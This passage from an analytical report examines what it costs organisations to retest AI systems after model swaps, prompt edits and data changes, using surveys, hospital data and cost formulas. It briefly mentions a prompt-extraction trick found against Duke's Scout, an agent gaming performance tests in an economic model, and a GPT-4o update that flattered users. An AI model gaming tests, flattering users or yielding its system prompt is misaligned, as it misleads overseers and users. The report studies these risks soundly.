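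Staff then have to repair the prompts. Tursio's old prompts passed 100% of its existing tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Failures included invented column names, missing sort orders and, on GPT-4.5-preview, output that Tursio's software could not read. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor and inferred less, so the staff replaced a short prompt with one that spelled out the rules and gave worked examples. They rewrote the prompts behind the failures and reran the tests until everything passed, so the final score was bound to be 100%. Testing the new prompts on fresh questions would be a better check of the repair.

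At Verint, by contrast, staff tried to adapt their prompt to one of the new models by hand, with Amazon's prompt-optimisation tool and with a program that searches for better prompts. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the old one. The time was not entirely wasted, since the team could not have known this without trying, but it shows how hard it is to predict how much rewriting a model change will need, if any.

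According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a question in a business application may pass through separate prompts that check its safety, classify it, rewrite it, answer it and format the answer, and each prompt needs retesting when the model changes. Tursio's software makes 33 model calls for an average question. Fixing one prompt can also change the input to the next, so the team has to test the whole chain as well as each prompt.

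### How long model swaps take

The broadest figures come from an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, which covered people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. The other figures concern only those companies:

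| Result of the swap | Share of companies that swapped |
|---|---|
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| New model did as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Company had to rework the application or go back to the old model | 45% |

These figures cover repair as well as testing, because VentureBeat asked about all engineering work beyond changing the model itself. It did not ask which parts of the application the companies had reworked. "A few weeks" could also mean one engineer's time or a whole team's. At $100 an hour, three weeks of work costs $12,000 for one engineer and $48,000 for a team of four.

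The sample was probably small. The August survey in the same series included 162 companies that named a main platform for running agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If the October survey was about that size, the 47% represents some 76 companies, and the 70% figure could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction by chance alone. Similarly, in a Zapier survey, 58% of respondents who had migrated said the process had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected. But Zapier sells software meant to make such moves easier, and it asked about changes of AI vendor, which can involve more than a new model.

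Two companies explained to VentureBeat why the work takes so long. One of them, PayPal, has changed the model in one application "many times", according to Ren Zhang, its head of AI product. In internal testing, before its shopping agent reached customers, PayPal also gave the agent a smaller, faster model and then fine-tuned it. Accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, because fine-tuning needs a specialist team and the company has to repeat it for every new model.

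At Box, which sells software for storing and managing company documents, the harness causes more of the difficulty. Ben Kus, its chief technology officer, said that engineers fit their software to the model they start with, and a new model "just maybe acts differently". In Kus's experience, the harness affects results more than the choice among leading models, so Box tests the two in combination. With three harnesses and four models, there are 12 combinations to test.

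Public code gives a rough check on these accounts. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined 3,931 changes to open-source projects that appeared to replace a retired model. The median change added 6 lines to an application that only sent prompts, 63 to an agent, 155 to an application that looked up documents and 693 to one with a fine-tuned model. Many of the changes were not real replacements, but the contrast was still large among those that two people had confirmed by hand, with 7 lines for prompt-only applications and 224 to 411 for the other kinds. The high figure for fine-tuned models fits PayPal's account.

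For a simple assistant, then, editing the code is a small job. If its owner still spends weeks on a swap, most of that time probably goes on testing, prompts and approvals. But Kim counted lines of code, not hours, and many open-source projects are much simpler than the systems in VentureBeat's survey.

### Sign-off and the cost of waiting

Many companies want a person to approve a change even after automated tests have passed. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports on a separate VentureBeat survey from August 2026 with 140 respondents. Among those whose companies use autonomous agents, 42% expected to keep human review of the agents' changes to live systems for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. When asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review. This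 was the most common answer, but its lead over monitoring tools was within the margin of error.

Past failures may explain some of this caution. Of respondents whose companies test before release, 61% said that in the previous year an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The rise from 20% to 42% may overstate the change among companies in general, because the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and a different group answered each month.

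Approval may take an expert only a few hours, but the change can wait much longer for a free slot or a committee meeting. The cost of the wait is roughly

cost of delay = days of waiting × benefit per day

The retailer's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month. If a new model could resolve an extra 2% of them without staff, and each of those 2,000 conversations would otherwise cost $5 in staff time, the new model would save $10,000 a month. A three-week delay would then cost about $7,000.

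A change can also make a system worse, as in the GPT-4o case described earlier, where a delay would have spared users the worse model. The retailer doesn't know whether a change is an improvement until it has tested it, so part of the $7,000 is the cost of finding out. Delay does the most harm when the old version is unsafe. If the change fixes a leak of customers' addresses, the leak continues during testing, and the retailer may do better to switch off the affected feature until testing ends.

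### Duke's first approval of Scout

The best-documented delay comes from a hospital system, and it concerns a first approval, not a re-evaluation. Scout, which Duke University's health system built for itself, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites the source of each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, set out the timetable:

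| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September–December 2025 | Randomised trial in seven specialties |
| January–April 2026 | Security and governance review |
| 3 April 2026 | Security approval |
| 27 April 2026 | Confirmation from the compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms |
| 9 July 2026 | Access across the health system, for 8,306 eligible accounts |

The security reviewers tried and failed to extract one patient's data while working in another's record. They found that a trick with unusual characters could make Scout reveal more of its system prompt than Duke intended, and that Duke had no independent way to verify the logs of who had asked what. Duke fixed both problems before the wider launch.

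The wait delayed a time saving for some clinicians, since those in the trial had finished their tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout. Duke kept a limited launch running throughout the review and added specialty groups to it, so other clinicians already had the benefit and the developers kept receiving feedback. Another ten weeks passed between the last approval and the full launch, and Yeh and colleagues do not attribute that time to testing.

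Duke would not necessarily need four months for each later change, because much of the review concerned access rights, logging and the movement of data, which a new model may not affect. According to Kim, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If every model change did need a four-month review, a deployer given only the minimum notice could lose its old model halfway through.

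Scout also kept changing after its approval. Between May and July, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window. Yeh and colleagues studied how clinicians used Scout and did not test its performance again, so their study gives no estimate of the staff time or delay that repeated testing would involve.

### What hospitals report about staffing

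Published hospital figures mostly describe the cost of running an AI system. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a tool that drafts notes from their conversations with patients. The tool had no apparent extra cost per user, but ten people worked on installing it, training clinicians and solving problems. At another health system that ran its own models, salaries exceeded $100,000 a year and the servers cost more than $200,000. Ten people at $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year, or about $417 per clinician. That estimate combines figures from two organisations and includes a lot of work besides testing, so it indicates the size of a support team but not the cost of re-evaluation.

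*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews 12 hospital deployments for evidence of the work that continues after launch. None of the studies it covers gives a monitoring cost that another hospital could use. The most detailed accounts come from three Taiwanese hospitals where AI drafts the notes that nurses hand over between shifts. The system cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to operate and saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours of nurses' time. Its evaluators did not directly measure the cost of monitoring it.

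UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, used dashboards and weekly reviews to monitor a note-drafting tool. After a small change to a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. The monitoring team noticed, and UW Health redesigned the template, retrained some of its staff and changed how it introduced new users to the tool. Wang and Wang give no cost for the monitoring or the repair.

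Economic studies of medical AI are rare. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found formal economic evaluations in only 4 of the 275 publications they charted. Wang and Wang cite a separate review of 117 economic evaluations, of which 57% reported operating costs and only 28% reported implementation costs. None of these figures gives a separate cost for retesting a system after a change, so any budget for that work has to rely on assumptions.

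### An illustrative annual budget

The table estimates what the retailer might spend on re-evaluation in a year. The numbers are illustrative. Staff time costs $100 an hour, including overheads.

| Work | Times a year | Staff hours each time | Computing each time | Cost each time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model swap | 3 | 120 | $2,000 | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| Prompt edit | 24 | 4 | $100 | $500 | $12,000 |
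| Data refresh | 12 | 9 | $100 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Suite upkeep | Ongoing | 200 in total | None | – | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **764 in total** | **$9,600 in total** | | **$86,000** |

The 120 hours for a model swap consist of 20 for new test cases, 30 for labelling, 25 for reading failures, 35 for repairing prompts and 10 for sign-off. The $2,000 for computing pays for one full round of 10,000 agent runs and a repeat of about half of them after the repairs. Maintaining the test suite involves adding about 400 test cases at 20 minutes each, correcting outdated answers and checking the grader.

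Staff time makes up 89% of the total. The 764 hours equal about 19 weeks of one person's work, and every extra $10 on the hourly rate adds $7,640. The budget leaves out the cost of delay, which at $7,000 per swap would add $21,000. It also leaves out rare, expensive repairs. A prompt edit that went as badly as UW Health's template change would cost far more than $500.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most:

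| Changed assumption | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A swap takes 20 staff hours, not 120 | $56,000 | −$30,000 |
| A swap takes 320 staff hours | $146,000 | +$60,000 |
| One swap a year, not three | $58,000 | −$28,000 |
| Six swaps a year | $128,000 | +$42,000 |
| 52 prompt edits a year, not 24 | $100,000 | +$14,000 |
| 24 data refreshes a year, not 12 | $98,000 | +$12,000 |
| Suite upkeep costs twice as much | $106,000 | +$20,000 |

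Staff time per swap affects the total most. The range in the table is plausible given VentureBeat's survey, in which 13% of companies that swapped a model needed almost no extra work and 36% needed more than a month. 320 hours is eight weeks of work for one person, or two weeks for a team of four.

The evidence conflicts on how often organisations swap models. Verint replaces its models about once a year, when a vendor withdraws them. Developers who use Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, move much faster. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that most of the AI traffic Vercel measured ran on models less than two months old. A retailer that kept up with them would make about six swaps a year. But Vercel's data covers new projects and experiments as well as established products, and a company with a working customer-service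 assistant has less reason to hurry. It can also save money by skipping versions, because each swap costs the retailer $14,000 and a new model has to be worth at least that much to justify it.

The budget also depends on how often the retailer tests its documents. New prices and policies reach the assistant every day, but the table assumes that staff check the changes once a month. A $1,000 check every day would raise the total to $439,000. Running the 1,000 short tests automatically, ten times each, costs $68, or about $25,000 a year if done daily. Adding these daily runs to the monthly checks would bring the total to about $111,000, as long as they seldom raised an alarm that someone had to investigate.

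## Whether the cost leads deployers to skip re-evaluation

The retailer budgets for testing every model swap and prompt edit, but it could save money by releasing some changes untested. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of the test and on who would be harmed by a regression the test would have caught.

### When a test is worth its price

A test prevents harm only if the change has caused a regression and the test catches it. A deployer that considers only its own interests gains by testing when

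c < p × s × b × L

Here c is the cost of the test, p is the chance that the change causes a harmful regression, and s is the chance that the test catches it. L is the total loss if nobody catches the regression, and b is the share of that loss that the deployer bears.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model will reveal customers' addresses, and the retailer's tests would catch the fault 80% of the time. A leak would cause $1 million of losses. The retailer would bear 30% of that through refunds, fines and lost business, and its customers would bear the rest. The value of the test is then

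to the retailer: 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $4,800

to everyone together: 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $16,000

If the test costs $10,000, the retailer saves money by skipping it, although the test would prevent $16,000 of expected harm. That price is close to the $10,500 that the retailer budgets for testing and sign-off when it swaps models. The other $3,500 of the $14,000 budget for a swap is for repairing prompts. The table uses the same values of s, b and L to show how likely a harmful regression must be before each kind of test pays for itself.

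| Change | Cost of testing | Pays for the retailer if p is above | Pays for everyone together if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | $500 | 0.21% | 0.06% |
| Data refresh | $1,000 | 0.42% | 0.13% |
| Model swap | $10,500 | 4.4% | 1.3% |

The retailer should therefore test its prompt edits unless it believes fewer than one in about 480 does serious harm. Cost is more likely to deter it from testing a model swap, although a swap changes more and probably carries a higher risk.

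The retailer would buy the $10,000 test if it had to bear at least 62.5% of the loss, for example because courts made it compensate its customers. A better test would not be enough, since even one that caught every regression would be worth only $6,000 to the retailer.

How much of the harm the retailer bears also depends on the kind of harm. If a new model quotes prices that are too high, the retailer loses sales. If the model leaks a customer's address, most of the harm falls on the customer, who may never learn where the leak came from. A retailer that wants to save money would therefore keep its tests of sales and accuracy and cut those that protect other people.

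The retailer has to guess p and s before it runs the test. It should also count the cost of delay, which would be $7,000 for the three-week wait described earlier. A test has no value if the deployer doesn't act on the result, as happened with the doubts that expert testers raised about GPT-4o.

### How often to test for unannounced changes

Silent updates and gradual shifts in what customers ask have no release date to prompt a test, so the retailer has to decide how often to check. Let T be the time between tests in years, λ the number of harmful regressions per year, and ℓ the loss per year from each unnoticed regression.

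The retailer runs 1/T tests a year, which cost c/T. A regression is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the next test finds it. The expected yearly loss from regressions is λℓT/2, and the total yearly cost is

c/T + λℓT/2

A longer interval saves money on tests but lets regressions continue for longer. To find the cheapest interval, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

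−c/T² + λℓ/2 = 0

T = √(2c/(λℓ))

Suppose a retailer pays $1,000 for each check, two harmful regressions occur each year, and each costs the retailer $100,000 a year until someone finds it. The best interval between checks is √(2,000/200,000) = 0.1 years, or about five weeks. At that interval, the retailer spends $10,000 a year on checks and expects to lose another $10,000 a year to regressions.

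If the price of a test falls from $1,000 to $250, the best interval between tests halves to about 18 days. The retailer tests twice as often, but its annual spending on testing and its expected losses each fall to $5,000.

Those figures count the losses to everyone. If the retailer bears only 30% of them, it will treat ℓ as $30,000 and wait 67 days between checks instead of 37. It still tests, but regressions last almost twice as long.

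The formula assumes that each run of the test suite catches every regression, that the retailer fixes the problem at once, and that regressions arrive at a steady rate. If each run had an independent 80% chance of catching a regression, the best interval would fall from 37 days to 30. But a suite with no test for a particular problem will miss it however often the retailer runs the suite.

Regressions also tend to follow releases, so the retailer should test straight after any change it knows about and use regular checks for changes it doesn't know about. Assuming a steady loss makes more sense for a wrong returns policy than for a leak of the whole customer database, which could do most of its damage in an hour.

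### What economic models predict

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a broader reason to expect firms to skip checks. In their theoretical model of an economy where AI agents do much of the work, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. As the two costs diverge, more tasks enter what they call the "runaway risk zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms there can profit by deploying agents without checking them, while other people bear much of the risk.

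Catalini and colleagues suggest that this also explains which AI products spread first. People can judge a chat reply or an image within seconds, so checking took little effort relative to the value of the output. Using AI to check longer and riskier work could make checking cheaper, but they warn that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. They want public investment in verification and liability rules that make firms pay for more of the harm, which would raise b in the formula above.

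The retailer's budget partly fits this account. Staff time makes up 89% of the budget, and its cost does not fall with token prices. But the retailer can reuse its test cases and labels, so re-evaluation depends less on new human work than checking every task an agent performs would. The model also contains no data on whether firms skip tests.

The skip-or-test formula suggests that a deployer will buy too little testing whenever it bears only part of the harm. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that this does not always hold for the economy as a whole. In Pinter's model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work. A coding agent, for example, might concentrate on passing performance tests without delivering the software the firm needs. The firm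 can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make such diversion less rewarding for the agent.

For a fixed amount of AI capacity, more verification reduces diversion. But when every firm verifies more, useful production grows and firms compete for the same workers. This raises wages, so each owner gains less than expected. If there is no risk of a disaster that affects all firms, a small cut in verification across the economy would then make people better off. If there is such a risk, verification also makes the disaster less likely, which may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

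Pinter also finds that people would benefit if all firms moved a little spending from additional AI capacity to verification. Firms would have less capacity but would divert less of it, and the shared risk would fall.

The result that verification can be excessive depends on a fixed supply of workers and on agents that respond to how profitable useful work is. Neither condition matters much for one retailer testing its customer-service assistant. Pinter shows that more verification is not always better for society, but the model does not measure how much verification deployers buy, and its illustrative parameter values came from asking language models.

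### What builds up when a deployer skips tests

*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, a paper about the most advanced AI systems, defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. This cost grows over time. The name comes from technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they choose a quick solution. Safety debt is harder to manage because a system's abilities and uses change unpredictably, some gaps need new scientific solutions, and attackers or the AI itself may exploit the gaps. The harm also falls largely on third parties, so the organisation that creates the debt may suffer little of it.

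The retailer's skipped tests are a much simpler case, and skipping them can reduce some of the testing cost. Suppose the retailer makes eight prompt edits without testing, then runs a test and finds that the assistant is leaking addresses. If it has saved every version of the prompt, it can find the edit responsible in three more rounds by testing the middle version and halving the remaining possibilities each time. At $500 a round, the four rounds cost $2,000, compared with $4,000 for testing all eight edits.

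But the assistant could have been leaking addresses since the first edit, and the harm to customers may far exceed the $2,000 the retailer saved on tests. The search also works less well if two edits cause the leak only in combination, or if the vendor changed the model during the same period.

### What US hospitals report

The best survey data on how often deployers evaluate their AI come from US hospitals. In a national survey, the American Hospital Association asks hospitals what share of their predictive AI models they have evaluated on their own data. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing sepsis or missing an appointment. Such evaluation is a central part of *local validation*, which means testing a system on the deployer's own data and in its workflow.

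Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analysed the answers for ASTP, the US government's health-technology office, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). The table covers the 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI built into their electronic patient records in 2024.

| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models | Don't know |
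|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after implementation | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of the hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models. Many more had evaluated only some, or their respondent didn't know. The survey went to each hospital's chief executive, with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology answer it. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, another department may still be monitoring them, but the hospital's oversight is at least poorly coordinated.

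Press reports often cite lower figures. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), for example, reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Both numbers come from a study of the 2023 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues in the journal *Health Affairs*. Chang and colleagues' figures for the same year explain the difference:

| Type of evaluation, 2023 | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models |
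|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 73% |

The 61% and 44% almost certainly count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) supports this reading by describing the earlier study's result as the share of hospitals that evaluated their models "consistently". Two of the three researchers had worked on that study. The remaining two-point gap for accuracy may reflect a different treatment of missing answers. Since 17% of hospitals had tested some or a few models for accuracy in 2023, the share that did no accuracy testing was below 39%.

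Everson and colleagues also used the strict count for 2024, and included hospitals whose models were not built into the patient record. In this wider group, 46.7% of hospitals carried out all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did not carry out any of the three for that many.

The strict count also varies widely between hospitals. The next table gives ASTP's 2024 figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

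| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

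Whether a hospital belongs to a system makes much more difference than how many beds it has. This fits a cost explanation, because ten similar hospitals in a system could share one $10,000 evaluation for $1,000 each. The gap also grew between 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals evaluating all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals, although the fall is small enough to be chance.

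Hospitals in one system may not decide separately, however. A head office can choose the models, test them and supply the survey answers for all its hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported nearly identical rates for the three kinds of evaluation, which suggests that a few large chains may account for much of the result.

The survey has other limits. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, notes that hospitals may have overstated how much they evaluate. Most important for this section, the survey had no question about whether hospitals retested a model after it changed. A hospital that checks a model once a year could truthfully report monitoring it, even if the vendor had updated it three times since the last check.

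The evaluation figures also concern predictive AI, while hospitals have quickly adopted systems that write text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Testing a written summary of a patient's visit takes different methods from testing a risk score, so the 2024 evaluation rates may not apply to these newer tools.

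UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) is a smaller, more recent survey of over two dozen health system leaders. Of these, 92% said they evaluated other companies' AI tools before deployment, with methods ranging from formal protocols to limited pilots. Only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for testing. UPMC is a hospital system that has developed such a platform, so it has an interest in the subject. The 92% figure again covers only testing before deployment and doesn't show how many health systems test again after an update.

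### What companies report after updates

A survey of companies in *AlphaEval*, a 2026 paper that introduces a set of tests for AI agents, comes closer to the question. Of the AI product builders surveyed, 63% had low confidence after each model update or prompt change that the new version was better.

Respondents who gave that answer may still have run the tests, since a team can run a suite and doubt the result because the scores are noisy or the grader is unreliable. In the survey's summary of what respondents needed, automated evaluation platforms had a weight of 0.47, compared with 0.18 for lower testing and running costs. Cost may matter more than those weights suggest, since an automated platform is partly a way to save staff time.

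Teams rely heavily on people to check their agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of surveyed teams used human checks, 52% used a language model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules. One team in the accompanying interviews used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent for each client based on feedback. Such a team cannot repeat its checks after every update without considerable work. But the human checks in the survey include approving an agent's actions during normal use, which is different from testing a new version before release.

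*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, found that teams often began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms a quick impression. Thirteen participants had tried to automate their tests, often with poor results, and some described standard metrics as "bordering on useless". Eleven had begun to turn informal checks into reusable tests, but most of their teams had not finished.

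In the skip-or-test formula, a test that catches few harmful regressions has a low s. If the retailer's $10,000 test caught only 10% of them, it would be worth $600 to the retailer and $2,000 to society as a whole. Skipping it would make sense for both, and the retailer would do better to spend the money on a test that works.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Running its full set of tests repeatedly was expensive, so the team adopted smaller fixed sets of questions. The team had records of 574 earlier runs, so it already tested often. Companies that rarely test are less likely to publish their methods, so examples like this one probably make deployers look more careful than they are.

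### Explanations other than cost

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggested several reasons a hospital might not evaluate its models: cost, underestimated harm, a lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody required evaluation. The survey did not measure how often each reason applied.

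Hospitals that develop their own models are more likely to evaluate them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues attributed this to the two tasks needing similar expertise. Hospitals with higher profit margins also evaluate more, which suggests that money is a factor. The two explanations are hard to separate because a richer hospital can hire more data scientists.

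A small hospital may have too few cases to learn much from a test, however much it spends. Suppose it treats 20 patients with sepsis in a year and its model identifies 16 of them. The measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A vendor update that lowered the rate by ten percentage points would be almost impossible to detect. The hospital could pool its data with similar hospitals, but this takes agreements and staff as well as money.

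In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four of them. Several groups can check a model more thoroughly than one, but each may assume that another has done the work. Nong told the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025) about earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres, where some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided.

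At the retailer, a manager may edit the prompt while engineers own the tests and the legal team worries about leaks. If nobody tells the engineers about the edit, they will not test it, even if the test costs nothing.

In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. A hospital may reasonably believe that a large vendor has already tested its product, and so think a regression is less likely. But the vendor's tests may not cover the hospital's own patients. In a press release quoted by Fierce Healthcare, Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf models, which were designed for patients who may look very different from their own.

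Trust in a large vendor does not seem to stop its customers from testing. Of the hospitals that use the leading vendor's health record software, 80% evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. The vendor's customers may also be richer or belong to larger hospital systems, so this comparison does not show that its software encourages testing.

**Underestimated harm.** Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may wrongly see administrative uses as less dangerous. At the University of California, San Francisco, staff examined a scheduling tool that predicted missed appointments from details such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The tool double-booked the slots of patients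 it predicted would miss their appointments, so if both patients arrived, each had less time with a clinician. Instead of double-booking, the health system chose to help patients who were likely to miss appointments with transport, childcare and flexible scheduling.

This case also fits the idea that deployers test less when other people bear the loss. Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals face medical liability for clinical mistakes but have less oversight in scheduling and billing. A patient whose appointment lasts five minutes because of double-booking is unlikely to sue. The survey pattern could therefore arise because hospitals misjudge the risk, because they correctly see that patients bear the loss, or both.

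Deployers can have too little time to test a replacement before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, while 36% of the companies that swapped models in VentureBeat's survey needed more than a month of extra engineering. If a deployer starts late, hiring more people may not help, because new staff first have to learn how the system works. Health-system leaders in UPMC's survey named limited resources, lack of time and a shortage of specialists as barriers to adopting AI, but did not rank them as reasons for skipping tests.

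No known study isolates the effect of cost on whether deployers re-evaluate. The hospital surveys compare organisations that differ in money, skills, data and vendors all at once, and the company surveys do not record what a test would have cost when a team decided to skip it. The evidence makes it plausible that cost plays a role, especially at independent hospitals, but does not show how many tests were skipped because of it.

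An experiment could test directly whether cost keeps hospitals from re-evaluating their models. Nong has proposed support for poorer hospitals modelled on the regional centres that helped them adopt electronic records. If a government paid for testing at some randomly chosen hospitals first, researchers could compare how often those hospitals and the rest tested their models after updates. A large difference would show that money had been an obstacle. To separate a lack of money from a lack of skills, some hospitals could receive cash and others the help of a trained evaluator.

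### Postponing the update instead

A deployer that does not want to pay for a test can also keep the old version. For the retailer, this usually means staying on a pinned version of the model. The skip-or-test formula omits this option, but the same figures can show when keeping the old version makes sense. The table assumes that the old version is safe and that the retailer can fix any regression it finds at no extra cost.

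| Choice | Expected cost to the retailer | Expected cost to everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Release the update untested | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Test it for $10,000, then release it | $11,200 | $14,000 |
| Keep the old version | The benefit of the update | The benefit of the update |

The cost of a tested release includes the regressions that the test would miss. The retailer will keep the old version if the update is worth less than $6,000 to it, and will release the update untested if it is worth more. Suppose the update would save the retailer $10,000 and bring no other benefit. The retailer would release it untested, but customers would bear $14,000 of the expected harm, so postponing the update would be better overall.

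If testing cost $3,000, a tested release would cost the retailer only $4,200, and the retailer would test and release any update worth more than that. Cheaper tests can therefore reduce both untested releases and postponed updates.

Hospitals show a similar pattern when they first adopt AI. Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals with few resources must either use tools they cannot validate or avoid AI and lose its possible benefits. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems.

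Everson and colleagues found that hospitals that evaluated their predictive models more thoroughly were less likely to be using generative AI already and more likely to be planning to adopt it within a year. Among hospitals that carried out all three kinds of evaluation for most or all models, 40.2% already used generative AI and another 40.2% planned to. Among those that carried out only one kind, the figures were 61.1% and 17.6%. The more thorough hospitals may have waited until they were ready to test the new tools. But for-profit hospitals may account for part of the difference, since they reported high evaluation rates and only 6.5% of them already used generative AI. The comparison also covers only first adoption, and hospitals may treat an update to a familiar tool differently.

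Waiting to install an update also has risks. If the update fixes a security fault, the old version still has it, and attackers may learn about it from the vendor's announcement. The retailer can test the fix separately if the vendor offers it without the other changes. Otherwise, it has to weigh the fault it knows about against the chance that the update introduces a new one.

A pinned version also keeps only the model fixed. A retailer that stops testing because it has postponed the model update will miss regressions caused by new documents, new kinds of questions and faults in the vendor's servers.

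The vendor will eventually withdraw the pinned model. Skipping versions saves money until then, but the switch may bring more changes at once, with a fixed deadline and no old model to return to if the tests fail. The retailer can reduce that risk by testing a possible replacement while the pinned model still has several months left, even if it does not plan to switch yet.

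## Which changes require re-evaluation under law and company policy

The retailer can postpone an update or release it untested because the law seldom tells an online shop to repeat its tests. The maker of a medical device has less choice, and so does the developer of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time. Laws and company policies name the events after which these organisations must evaluate a system again. The choice of event, or *trigger*, decides how often they pay:

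yearly cost = number of times the trigger is met × cost of one evaluation

Suppose a rule required the retailer to run the full test it budgets for a model swap, at $10,500 each time. The retailer makes three model swaps, 24 prompt edits and 12 data refreshes a year. The table shows what the rule would cost per year under four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What would count for the retailer | Full tests a year | Yearly cost |
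|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Every swap, edit and refresh | 39 | $409,500 |
| A change judged significant | The three model swaps | 3 | $31,500 |
| A measured jump in capability | One swap to a much stronger model | 1 | $10,500 |
| A fixed calendar | One test each quarter | 4 | $42,000 |

### How each trigger can fail

If every change required a full test, the retailer would have to spend $10,500 after correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's greeting. It would probably leave small faults in place or release its edits in batches, which makes a regression harder to trace. It would also miss silent updates, because it wouldn't know that anything had changed.

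A rule that covers only significant changes avoids the spelling-mistake problem, but the organisation that pays for the test often decides which changes are significant. Even an honest decision-maker can overlook small changes that add up. Suppose the retailer must run a full test whenever a change raises the assistant's failure rate by more than half a percentage point. If each of its 24 prompt edits raises the rate by 0.1 points, no edit requires a test, but the rate rises by 2.4 points over the year.

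The retailer can close this gap by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested. The sixth edit would then bring the total rise to 0.6 points and require a test. The retailer would run four such tests a year for $42,000. But measuring a rise of 0.1 points after each edit would be too expensive, since even a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes thousands of test cases to detect. The retailer would do better to count its edits and test after every sixth one.

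A trigger based on capability can miss changes in behaviour. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users was a routine release, and fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals without making the models notably more capable.

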